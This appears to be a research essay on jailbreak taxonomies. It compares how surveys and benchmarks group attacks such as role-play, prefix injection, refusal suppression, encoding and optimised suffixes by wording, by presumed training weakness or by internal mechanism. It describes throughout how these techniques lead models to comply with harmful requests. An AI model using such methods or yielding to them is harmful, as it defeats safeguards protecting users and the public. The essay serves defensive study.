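# Do Jailbreak Taxonomies Group Attacks by Wording or by Mechanism?

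## Jailbreaks and the meanings of "mechanism"

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Researchers have published dozens of ways to write one, and they build taxonomies that sort jailbreaks into attack families such as role-play or encoding. Many taxonomies group jailbreaks by surface form, which is the visible wording, format, language and style of the prompt. But a jailbreak works by changing something in the model's computation, and two prompts that look alike may not change the same thing. Researchers disagree about how closely the families match these internal changes, partly because they use the word "mechanism" for at least four different things.

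### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it some knowledge of nearly everything people write about, including harmful subjects. They then train it to follow instructions. In safety training, human raters or other AI models judge its answers, and the developers adjust the model so that it refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones. The harmful knowledge can remain after safety training. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) cites an analysis of one such training method, which found that toxic knowledge stayed in the model, where a jailbreak could still reach it.

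Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of an attack. The attacker has a prompt P that asks for something the developers trained the model to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the reply answers P on topic and fails if the model refuses. A third label, "unclear", covers replies that do neither, for instance because the model misunderstood P′. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), write the modification as a function, P′ = T(P), where T is whatever the attacker does to the request. They judge the reply against P and ignore P′, because T may change the surface form too much for a judge to match the reply to the original intent. The definition doesn't limit what T can be, and attackers have used a wide range of transformations.

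The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test run by an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce some published rates, partly because studies define success differently. Success can mean the absence of an explicit refusal, a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. Rates also depend heavily on the model. Ball and colleagues recorded 86% for one machine-optimised attack on Vicuna 7B and 13% for the same attack on MPT 7B.

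### The main families of attack

Five families of jailbreak recur. Role-play attacks give the model a character or a fictional scene where the forbidden answer would seem to fit. Refusal-suppression attacks tell the model not to use the phrases with which models usually decline, or ask it to begin with a cooperative opening. Encoding and translation attacks put the request into a cipher, an unusual format or a language that safety training covered thinly. Machine-optimised attacks use a program to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the request. These strings are often gibberish to a human reader. Few-shot and many-shot attacks, named for the number of examples they use, fill one long prompt with examples of an assistant answering requests it should refuse, then put the real request at the end.

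*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coarser division. It separates token-level attacks, which search over individual tokens (words or pieces of words), from prompt-level attacks, which work through the meaning of the text and usually read naturally. Many taxonomies leave out attacks that spread over several turns of conversation.

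Some real attacks belong to more than one family. Ball and colleagues, for example, used a jailbreak that combines a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and a machine-optimised ending on the Llama models, which resisted most of their other attacks. Taxonomies differ in how they classify such combinations. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng), a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, gives a composite attack several labels. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the taxonomy paper behind the MLCommons benchmark, assigns every prompt to exactly one category by its dominant manipulation and sets aside prompts in which none clearly dominates.

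### Tools for comparing prompts and looking inside models

Researchers often compare the text of prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Because embeddings are computed without the model under attack, they can show which prompts read alike but do not measure how those prompts affect that model.

Work on the target model itself starts from its activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer (one of its successive processing stages) and word position while reading a prompt. A direction is a line in the space of these numbers along which some property varies, such as how harmful the request is. Researchers often find directions by subtraction. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues ran harmful questions with and without the jailbreak, took the difference in activations at the last token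 of the instruction, and averaged over 282 such pairs to get one direction at each layer.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each list has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Replacing b with (−4, 3) makes the sum −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. Replacing it with (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction from a, gives −1. Researchers apply this formula to both text embeddings and directions inside a model, and the results are easy to confuse. A high score means that the prompts read alike if it compares two embeddings, but that the attacks push the model's activations the same way if it compares two jailbreak directions.

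A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so a good probe does not establish that the model uses the information to generate its response.

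Steering is a more direct test. The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and observes how the behaviour changes. Ball and colleagues could make models refuse harmless questions by adding a harmfulness direction. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) note in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that too small a change to the activations may have no effect, while too large a change may produce nonsense.

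Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another run. Kumar and Ahuja copy activations from a run in which the model refused a plain request into a run in which a jailbreak succeeded, and look for the ones that bring the refusal back. The two prompts usually differ in length, so Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip positions in the plain request until the two line up.

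A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once, and rebuilds the original activation from them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classes the method as unsupervised, unlike probing, because researchers don't specify which concepts to find and instead interpret the features afterwards. The features an SAE finds depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

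All these tools are limited because they examine activations, which pass through mechanisms that lie in the model's parameters and architecture, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. A shift along a direction is therefore evidence about an internal mechanism, but a full account would also have to explain how the model produced the shift.

### Four things called "mechanism"

Sometimes "mechanism" means how the attacker produced the prompt. Xu and colleagues define each of their seven classes of attack by "a distinct underlying mechanism", and several of these are ways of producing prompts: a search guided by signals such as the model's output probabilities, a second language model that writes and revises prompts, or controlled mutation of finished templates. Other classes are based on rhetorical strategy or on weaknesses of particular models, so the taxonomy uses "mechanism" in more than one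 sense.

More often, "mechanism" means the persuasive or formatting technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families by the "primary mechanism" that gets them past safeguards, and most of the names, such as impersonation, persuasion and encoding, describe techniques visible in the prompt. The MLCommons taxonomy is the most explicit case. Maple and colleagues call it "mechanism-first" and contrast it with groupings by stylistic pattern, but membership in its categories depends "solely on the observable properties of the prompt". They chose this rule because different organisations must be able to label the same prompt the same way, and because the benchmark tests models only through their ordinary prompt interface. The labels therefore don't identify what happens inside the model when an attack works.

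In a third sense, "mechanism" means the weakness in training that an attack seems to exploit. Wei and colleagues proposed two: competing objectives, where helpfulness and safety conflict, and mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to cover inputs the model can otherwise handle. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks this way. However, these weaknesses are inferred. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the pair as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

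Finally, researchers who study activations use "mechanism" to mean the internal change that causes the model to comply. For Ball and colleagues, this is a shift that several types of jailbreak might share. Kumar and Ahuja look for the smallest set of changes that would turn one successful jailbreak back into a refusal. This is the only sense that directly concerns the model's computation, and "internal mechanism" is the clearest name for it.

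PAIR, a well-known attack in which one language model writes and refines prompts against another, shows how much the meanings of "mechanism" can differ. Xu and colleagues classify it with attacks that use a language model to write the prompt. Zhou and colleagues classify it under two presumed weaknesses of the target model, learned human behaviour patterns and the thinning of attention over long contexts. These descriptions can both be correct, but neither includes a measurement of what PAIR changes inside the target model.

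An invented case makes the gap plain. Suppose that three attacks all succeed against the same model.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker produced it | By hand | By hand | By a search program |
| Technique | Role-play | Role-play | Meaningless string |
| Presumed weakness | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Input unlike the safety training data |
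| Internal change | The harmfulness signal drops | The harmfulness signal stays high, but refusal does not follow | The harmfulness signal drops |

Attacks A and B are produced the same way, use the same technique and are presumed to exploit the same weakness, so any taxonomy based on those features would group them together, even though they do different things inside the model. Attacks A and C cause the same internal change, but a reader of the prompts would see nothing in common between them. Attack B is plausible, since Kumar and Ahuja cite experiments suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so that a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it.

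### What depends on the grouping

A filter that looks for role-play wording would stop A and B but miss C. A defence that restores the harmfulness signal would stop A and C but do little about B. Developers cannot test a defence on every attack, since new ones keep appearing, so they test it on some members of a family and assume it covers the others. That assumption is sound only if the attacks in the family work for the same reason. Developers cannot tell this from success rates because, as Xu and colleagues warn, two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different vulnerabilities and need different defences.

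Benchmarks depend on the same assumption when they claim coverage by counting families. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", its finest divisions. For the v1.0 benchmark, Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks, with at least one leaf from each category, and they acknowledge that this doesn't cover every leaf. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so at least five leaves went untested. How much that matters depends on whether the leaves of a category share an internal mechanism. If they don't, a good result on one leaf provides little evidence about the others. If several categories share one mechanism, the eight categories provide fewer than eight independent tests. When an attack yields invalid prompts, the testers replace them with prompts from a different attack in the same category, which treats the two attacks as interchangeable.

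The v1.0 results contain a hint that this could go wrong. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but it fell for three of the larger models. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including real robustness, errors by the automated judges, and failure to understand the altered prompts. Another is that these models refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. Such a model would score well on familiar wording but might still comply with a new-looking prompt that exploited the same internal weakness.

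## Grouping attacks by their text

Most automatic methods for grouping jailbreaks compare only the text of the prompts. Critics argue that these methods group prompts by shared wording, which arises because people copy prompts from one another or write them in the same genre, whether or not the prompts work for the same reason. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) write that existing taxonomies "largely capture surface form or generation method", and Zhou and colleagues make a similar complaint in their survey. The best case for grouping by text is practical, since researchers can do it even when they can't inspect the model under attack, and it may be enough for a filter that reads only prompts.

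### From a pile of prompts to named groups

The collection of prompts limits which groups an automatic method can find. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based largely on users' tags. People post these prompts for others to reuse, so a collection of them is bound to contain many near-copies.

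*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started from two large logs of ordinary conversations with chatbots. Before grouping any attacks, the researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from one small, lightly safety-trained model. About 16,850 prompts remained.

The next choice is how to measure similarity. Shen and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning "role" into "rule" takes one replacement. A common way to convert the distance into a similarity score is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 here. Edit distance is good at finding copies, but two prompts that express the same idea in different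 words get a low similarity score. Embeddings can group such paraphrases together, but they can also group prompts that share only a topic.

For *WildTeaming at Scale*, researchers read about 200 prompts by hand and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 go through the whole collection. For each prompt, GPT-4 extracted the plain request and listed the tactics that disguised it, defining each new one. This produced 105,438 tactics, or about six per prompt. The researchers then embedded the definitions rather than the prompts, and merged tactics with similar definitions. They ignored the tactics' names because GPT-4 often gave very different names to the same idea. The clusters are therefore groups of descriptions that GPT-4 wrote, and a single prompt can contribute to several of them.

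Embedding the text of prompts can lead to the opposite conclusion from embedding descriptions of their tactics. The same project compared PAIR with AutoDAN, a program that evolves new attacks from prompts that people wrote. When the target was Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN's successful prompts were nearly uniform in text, with an average similarity of 0.969, against 0.530 for PAIR. Yet the researchers counted 36 clusters of tactics in AutoDAN's prompts and only 27 in PAIR's, probably because a long template can hold many tactics and repeat them in every copy.

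Two prompts are then linked if their similarity passes a threshold. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C of 0.55, and A and C of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, all three form one group because A and C are both linked to B, although A and C have little in common. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves C by itself. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after looking at the spread of scores across all pairs, which kept 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500 out of roughly 986,000.

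They divided the resulting network into communities using the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. It found 131 communities, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. Three other algorithms found similar numbers, between 127 and 140. This is limited evidence that the communities are stable, because prompts can move between groups without changing the number of groups, and because all four algorithms worked from the same threshold.

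The WildTeaming researchers grouped their 105,438 tactics into 5,688 clusters, using a threshold of 0.75. The two chat logs had separately yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. The combined total is only about 740 less than their sum, which suggests that most clusters contained tactics from only one of the logs. A third log would probably have added many more clusters, so the total partly reflects the size of the sample.

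The last step is to name the groups. Shen and colleagues named the 11 largest communities by hand after inspecting their prompts. A language model can do this faster, and *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) tests how consistent its labels are, though on research papers instead of jailbreaks. Given the same 16 key concepts for a cluster on each of five runs, ChatGPT produced labels that barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983. With 12, 8 and 4 concepts, the similarity to the original labels fell to 0.963, 0.947 and 0.926. A repeatable label is therefore not evidence that the cluster is sound, since it may come from giving the model the same summary every time.

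Labelling can also force prompts into groups where they don't belong. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a general method for sorting texts, a language model gets each text with the cluster names and descriptions, and it may answer "none". Without that option, the model would have to put every odd prompt in whichever cluster seemed nearest. Users can also tune the model's instructions so that its labels agree with a small set of human labels. This would bring jailbreak labels closer to what people see when they read a prompt, but they can't see an internal mechanism in it either.

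### What holds the groups together

There is good evidence that copied templates form tight clusters. Shen and colleagues listed the most distinctive words of each large community, and many are the names of invented characters or of a pretended "developer mode". Different writers are unlikely to have come up with these independently. The researchers also tracked how communities spread. Variants of the earliest one appeared on other forums about a month after the original, and websites typically picked up a jailbreak 23 days after Reddit or Discord. These groups are useful for tracing who copied whom. However, the method, called phenetics when biologists apply it to organisms, groups prompts by overall similarity and cannot show which of the shared words matter.

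Some communities are much looser than others. Their average closeness, which measures how near a community's prompts are to one another in the network, ranged from 0.463 to 0.975. Yet each community received a single name, and the names refer to different kinds of things. "Toxic" describes the style of answer the prompts demand, "Opposite" a structure with two contrasting characters, and "Virtualization" a fictional setting that contains the request. A person assigned these names, so language models are not alone in giving tidy names to loose clusters.

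Embeddings also seem to mix tactic with genre. When Shen and colleagues embedded all their prompts and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, most jailbreaks landed near ordinary prompts about games and stories. They inspected these neighbours and found that many were harmless requests for ChatGPT to play a character. The embedding had picked up role-play, a real feature of the attacks, but it did not separate role-play that defeats a safeguard from harmless role-play. Reducing an embedding from 384 numbers to two can distort distances, so the map is only suggestive.

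A taxonomy can mix different kinds of category before any clustering. The 35 tactics that people defined by hand for *WildTeaming at Scale* include a polite tone, which is a style. Wrapping a request in JSON and wrapping it in CSV count as separate tactics, although a model may well respond to both for the same reason. Role-play as a sexual character combines a tactic with a topic, and another entry is a rare kind of harmful request with no disguise. GPT-4 started from this list, so better embeddings alone would not have produced clusters of a single kind.

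Text can also carry traces of the program that wrote it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that screen prompts and answers for misuse, found that a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful content, well ahead of its rivals. Another Mistral model had written part of the test data. After a model from outside the test paraphrased 380 of the machine-written requests, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. The requests were plain, and the result comes from a single early run. Still, many jailbreak collections are now partly machine-written, and clustering them could separate prompts by their generator.

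However good the clustering, grouping attacks by text also misses how their success varies between models, because a prompt has the same text whichever model receives it. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. Translating the questions into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5, 8% on Llama 2 and 1% on PaLM2. The paper suggests that the stronger models are more exposed because they understand the language. Measurements taken on each model, such as clusters of its activations, could register these differences.

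### How far to trust the labels

Researchers often skip the clustering and have a model assign each prompt to a family directly. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this with BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The researchers trained one classifier for each type of jailbreak and report an accuracy above 80% for every type. This supports the view that jailbreak types are largely a matter of wording, since the classifiers used only the prompts' text, but accuracy can overstate how well a classifier recognizes a type. If a type covers a tenth of the prompts, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The researchers then used the classifiers' labels in their experiments on detecting new kinds of jailbreak, so any labeling errors carried over.

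GPT-5, a much larger model, did worse on a harder task. The *Guarding the Guardrails* team ran a challenge in which 48 students attacked an Italian chatbot, and then labelled the dialogues by hand. The team gave GPT-5 the 91 successful dialogues that suited the test, without the chatbot's final answer, and asked which techniques were likely to make the chatbot comply. GPT-5 recovered 22% of the human labels at the level of the seven main families, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy.

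Several things may have lowered these figures. Most of the conversations in the challenge were in Italian, they ran over several turns, and the human labellers usually gave each one more than one label. GPT-5 also had to judge which techniques would work, not just which were present. Newer models may do better. Even so, if one careful reader assigns a family name and another mostly misses it, the name is weak evidence of how an attack works.

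Agreement between several models is not a sufficient check either. Hossain and colleagues had six open models sort plain harmful requests into cybercrime topics such as phishing and malware, before adding any jailbreak tactics. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

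If labellers agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1. The six models scored between 0.37 and 0.80 within individual categories but only 0.053 overall. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low overall score to the number of categories and to their strict scoring, which counts only whether each model sided with the majority. The three people who checked a sample for Shen and colleagues reached 0.925, but they only had to decide whether a prompt was a jailbreak.

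Two human experts then labelled 300 of the prompts. They agreed with each other on 72.6%, and the models' majority label matched one expert's on 54.2% and the other's on 64.8%. Where the experts agreed, the models matched them 71.1% of the time. Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous models are a reliable proxy for expert judgement, but this figure doesn't show that, because it covers prompts on which the experts agreed, not those on which the models did. Attacks that use USB devices are a counterexample in their own results. The models agreed fairly well on these, with a kappa of 0.65, and the experts agreed on 97% of them, yet the models' label never matched the experts'. The labels also describe the topic of a request, which is usually easier to recognise than the tactic used with it.

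### When wording is enough

One reply to the critics is that wording sometimes determines whether an attack works. In November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that 39 of their 55 test prompts worked less than 10% of the time on a new version of ChatGPT, and inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard. They then reworded the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. The safeguard was apparently reacting to particular phrases. But the result is also a reason to be cautious about text clusters, because a prompt with a tenth of its words changed would normally stay in the same cluster as the original, even though its success rate could be very different.

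Chu and colleagues report an even clearer case, in which three well-known jailbreak templates never worked on Llama 3.1, even with questions about adult content that the model always answered when asked plainly. The template seems to have triggered the refusal. For that model, prompts that share the template do form a group with a shared cause of refusal, but the critics question whether attacks that succeed do so for the same reason.

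The stronger reply is that a filter placed in front of a model can detect an attack without identifying why it works, and shared wording makes detection easier. The best evidence comes from the defence tests in *JailbreakRadar*. Chu and colleagues sort their 17 attacks into six categories according to how the attacker produces them: by copying prompts from the internet, obfuscating the request, using heuristic search, using feedback from each attempt, training a model to write attacks, or changing the target's generation settings without altering the question. They put several filters in front of the models, including Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that takes only the prompt as input. The table gives average success rates over the models on which they could run each attack.

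| Attack | How the attacker produces it | Starts from a known jailbreak? | No filter | With Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Heuristic search | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Heuristic search | Yes | 58% | 1% |
| MasterKey | Trained attack model | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Trained attack model | No | 34% | 29% |
| GCG | Feedback | No | 57% | 12% |
| TAP | Feedback | No | 65% | 59% |
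| DrAttack | Obfuscation | No | 63% | 57% |

Whether an attack starts from a known jailbreak predicts Prompt Guard's effect on it better than the attack's category does. MasterKey and AdvPrompter belong to the same category, but the filter stopped one almost completely and barely affected the other. Attacks that start from known jailbreaks inherit their wording, which makes them easy to recognise. GCG is a partial exception because it produces near-gibberish, which is recognisable in another way. A filter that checks only for improbable text cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but had no effect on TAP. For choosing a filter, grouping attacks by their text would have been more useful than grouping them by how they are produced, though less useful against attacks that produce varied, natural prompts. With all eight defences in place, TAP still succeeded 19% of the time and DrAttack 36%.

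A taxonomy can help a detector even if the detector cannot apply it well. In a second test, *Guarding the Guardrails* asked GPT-5 only whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 66% of the 91 successful attacks without the taxonomy and 78% with it. The test included no innocent conversations, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the taxonomy might have added.

*BELLS-O* measures false alarms directly, and its taxonomy is designed for testing filters. Waibl and colleagues define 13 techniques in three categories: obfuscating language and symbols, using psychological techniques such as role-play, and placing a harmful request among harmless material. They leave out prompts that a program has optimised against a particular model, because a filter should work whichever model it protects. They also don't check whether each prompt would have succeeded, since a filter should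 block a dangerous prompt either way. The critics' main objection doesn't apply to this taxonomy because it isn't meant to describe internal mechanisms.

Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on both harmful and harmless requests placed in jailbreak wrappers. Across their jailbreak tests, the median dedicated detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge harm. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, at 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. They conclude that the dedicated detectors respond to the form of an attack and not to the intent behind it. Flags on harmless requests count as errors only because the benchmark treats a harmless request as harmless even in a jailbreak wrapper. An operator who wants to block everything that looks like a jailbreak could accept these errors, but one whose customers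 write fiction or role-play games probably could not.

A pattern that is obvious to people may also be hard for a filter to detect. ASCII art (letters drawn with keyboard characters) is among the easiest techniques to recognize on sight, but the median detection rate was 43.1% for dedicated detectors and 10.1% for general models. The two detectors that caught it also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

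## Grouping attacks by the weakness they seem to exploit

Someone who knows how developers train chat models can group jailbreaks by the part of that training each one seems to defeat, rather than by wording. Supporters of this approach argue that it classifies attacks by mechanism without requiring access to the model's internals. That would be a large advantage, because most people who test commercial models can only send them prompts.

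### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei and colleagues started this approach in 2023 by proposing two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Their first example of competing objectives was prefix injection, in which the prompt asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because text that opens with agreement rarely continues with a refusal. Their other example was refusal suppression, in which the prompt forbids common refusal phrases, so a model that follows the instruction has few ways to refuse.

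Mismatched generalisation is a gap in what safety training covers. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to read rare languages, simple ciphers and odd formats, but safety training uses far fewer examples. The model may therefore understand a request in a form those examples missed without having learned to refuse it. The two weaknesses suggest different remedies. Adding ciphers to safety training would narrow this gap, but it would not settle what a model should do when an instruction to help conflicts with a rule against harm.

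To test the idea, Wei and colleagues designed simple new attacks around each weakness, and the attacks worked. This was good evidence that the two weaknesses are useful for inventing attacks, but weaker evidence about why the models failed, since an attack can succeed for a reason its designer never considered.

### Four later schemes

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, by researchers at the University of Granada, redefines the two weaknesses as regions in a space of possible answers, where each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and separately for harmfulness. Competing objectives occupy the region where answers are both helpful and harmful, so training encourages the model both to answer and to refuse. Mismatched generalisation covers material that was in the pretraining data but not in the safety data. The researchers add a third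 region, lack of robustness, where the safety data contain some relevant examples but too few for the model to learn a stable rule. A small change to the prompt, such as a typo, can then make the model answer. Attacks that exploit more than one weakness go into a "mixed" category.

These regions are hard to identify in practice. Mismatched generalisation means the safety data held no examples of a certain kind, while lack of robustness means they held only a few. Developers seldom publish those data, so someone looking at a misspelled request has no way to tell which applies.

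The *Guarding the Guardrails* team, at Sapienza University of Rome, built its seven families by merging earlier classifications and adjusting them to fit the dialogues from its student challenge. The families are:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation, or claiming special authority over the model
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, or burying the request in complex or distracting material
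- encoding and obfuscation
- goal conflict
- data poisoning, which here means filling the conversation with bad examples or false premises, and has nothing to do with tampering with training data

The team links encoding and obfuscation to mismatched generalisation, and goal conflict to competing objectives. It bases the other families more on earlier lists of techniques and on what the students tried.

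Zhou and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to define the weaknesses formally. They sorted the 43 methods in their survey, from 36 papers, by four vulnerabilities. Two come from training. Out-of-distribution attacks exploit gaps in the training data, and "implicit pattern" attacks exploit human habits the model has picked up, such as deferring to authority. The other two arise while the model writes a reply. In attention dilution, extra material draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. In prefix dependency, the model continues from what it has already written without re-evaluating it.

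Their definition of attention dilution has two parts, and the difference between them matters. One is a length ratio:

length ratio = length of the modified prompt / length of the original request

A 20-word request inside an 800-word prompt gives a length ratio of 40. The other part, the attention ratio, divides the model's attention to the distracting material by its attention to the harmful request. The length ratio can be calculated from the text alone, but the attention ratio requires measurements inside a model. All three authors read the papers and separately labelled each method against the definitions, then settled their disagreements by discussion and returned to borderline cases at the end. This makes the labels more consistent, though a different team reading the same papers might still choose different ones.

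In the MLCommons taxonomy paper, Maple and colleagues divide attacks into four families with two categories each. Perturbation changes the wording of a request while preserving its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in unusual characters or puts it in a structured container. Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, or give it a role in which the rules seem not to apply. Composition and ordering attacks arrange harmless and harmful pieces within one prompt. The team drafted the taxonomy from existing knowledge, sorted published attacks into it, and revised it until every attack fitted exactly one category, so the fit is not evidence that attacks naturally fall into separate kinds.

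### Where the schemes agree

The table shows where the five schemes put three of the main attack families.

| Scheme | Role-play | Encoding and translation | Machine-optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | No category of their own |
| Granada researchers | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Lack of robustness |
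| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation, or a separate "automatic" group |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly implicit pattern, with attention dilution | Mostly out-of-distribution | Prefix dependency, with implicit pattern |
| MLCommons | Overt carriers | Encoding abuse (translation is out of scope) | Perturbation |

The schemes agree most closely on encoding attacks. All of them separate encoding from role-play, and four attribute its success to unfamiliar input or limited safety training. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the later researchers had read Wei and colleagues and often started from their categories.

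The taxonomies agree less about role-play. Wei and colleagues and the Granada researchers attribute it to a conflict between objectives, but the Sapienza team leaves role-play out of its goal-conflict family. Zhou and colleagues label persona modulation, which gives the model a character, as both implicit pattern and attention dilution. But they label DeepInception, which nests one fictional scene inside another, only as attention dilution. The Granada researchers put both persona attacks and nested-story attacks under the same weakness.

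The schemes differ most in how they classify machine-optimised strings, such as those GCG produces. *Guarding the Guardrails* includes these strings in its definition of encoding and obfuscation but counts attacks that relied on them separately in its data. Zhou and colleagues treat prefix dependency as the main weakness exploited, because GCG searches for strings that shift the model towards compliance. They also label GCG a "search-based implicit pattern" attack. The implicit pattern category is supposed to cover learned human behaviour, so it is an odd fit for near-gibberish, but GCG may have received the label because of how the attacker finds the string.

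Attacks that make the reply begin with agreement are also hard to classify. Wei and colleagues say they exploit competing objectives. The Granada researchers class them as mismatched generalisation, arguing that the model's safety training does not carry over to a reply already under way. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the way models generate text one piece at a time. All three explanations are plausible, but they differ on what fails, and we can't tell which is right by rereading the prompt.

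### One label or several

Some of the disagreement arises because real attacks combine techniques. Of the 43 methods Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 31 have labels from more than one of the four vulnerability types, and two have labels from all four. The implicit pattern category applies to 34 methods, about four-fifths of the total, so it does little to distinguish them.

Multiple labels also make success rates hard to interpret. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, 185 of the 1,364 dialogues ended in a successful attack, but the successes listed for the seven families add up to 311 because one dialogue can count towards several families. A family's rate therefore depends partly on which other techniques were used in the same dialogues. The most effective pair of techniques was prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, which sets a legitimate aim beside a harmful one. This pair succeeded in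 6 of 20 dialogues, or 30%. Prefix injection succeeded 31% of the time across all its combinations, so there is no sign in this small sample that the second technique added anything.

MLCommons avoids double counting by assigning each attack to one leaf of its taxonomy, according to what Maple and colleagues call its "dominant mechanism". This makes results easier to compare between releases. But calling a mechanism dominant is a claim about what makes the attack work. If a role-play scene and refusal suppression each work 10% of the time alone but 60% of the time together, neither dominates, and either label would mislead. A tester could discover this by running the parts separately, without access to the model's internals, but the MLCommons rule only requires reading the prompt. Authorised auditors can see the specific attacks, but other outsiders can't check how they were labelled, because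 MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them.

Giving each attack one label is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark. Researchers who want to find out why attacks work are safer using several labels, and they can learn the most from attacks that use a single technique.

### Templates and wrappers

Two of the eight MLCommons categories are "role-play and templates" and "wrappers and schemas", which sound more like kinds of text than kinds of mechanism. A template is a prompt with a slot for the harmful request, so an attacker can reuse it. Calling a prompt a template doesn't explain why a model complies with it, because the text around the slot could contain a character, a false claim of authority or a long distraction. The previous MLCommons benchmark, released in October 2025, already had a heading for template-based attacks, alongside headings for encoding-based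 and optimisation-based attacks.

"Wrapper" more plausibly describes a mechanism. It refers to a structured container, such as JSON or Markdown, and Maple and colleagues suggest that containers change how a model parses its input. If that is right, JSON and Markdown wrappers should work for the same reason. But the category includes any prompt with a structured container, whether or not the container changes the parsing. The Sapienza team describes similar attacks as a combination of obfuscation and cognitive overload, which is a different explanation for the same visible feature.

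One way to tell whether a category describes a mechanism or a form is to check whether evidence about a model could move a prompt out of it. If researchers found that a certain JSON prompt succeeded only because of a persuasive sentence inside it, the prompt would have to change category in a classification by mechanism. Under the MLCommons rule, it would change category only if someone reread the text and changed their mind about which feature dominated.

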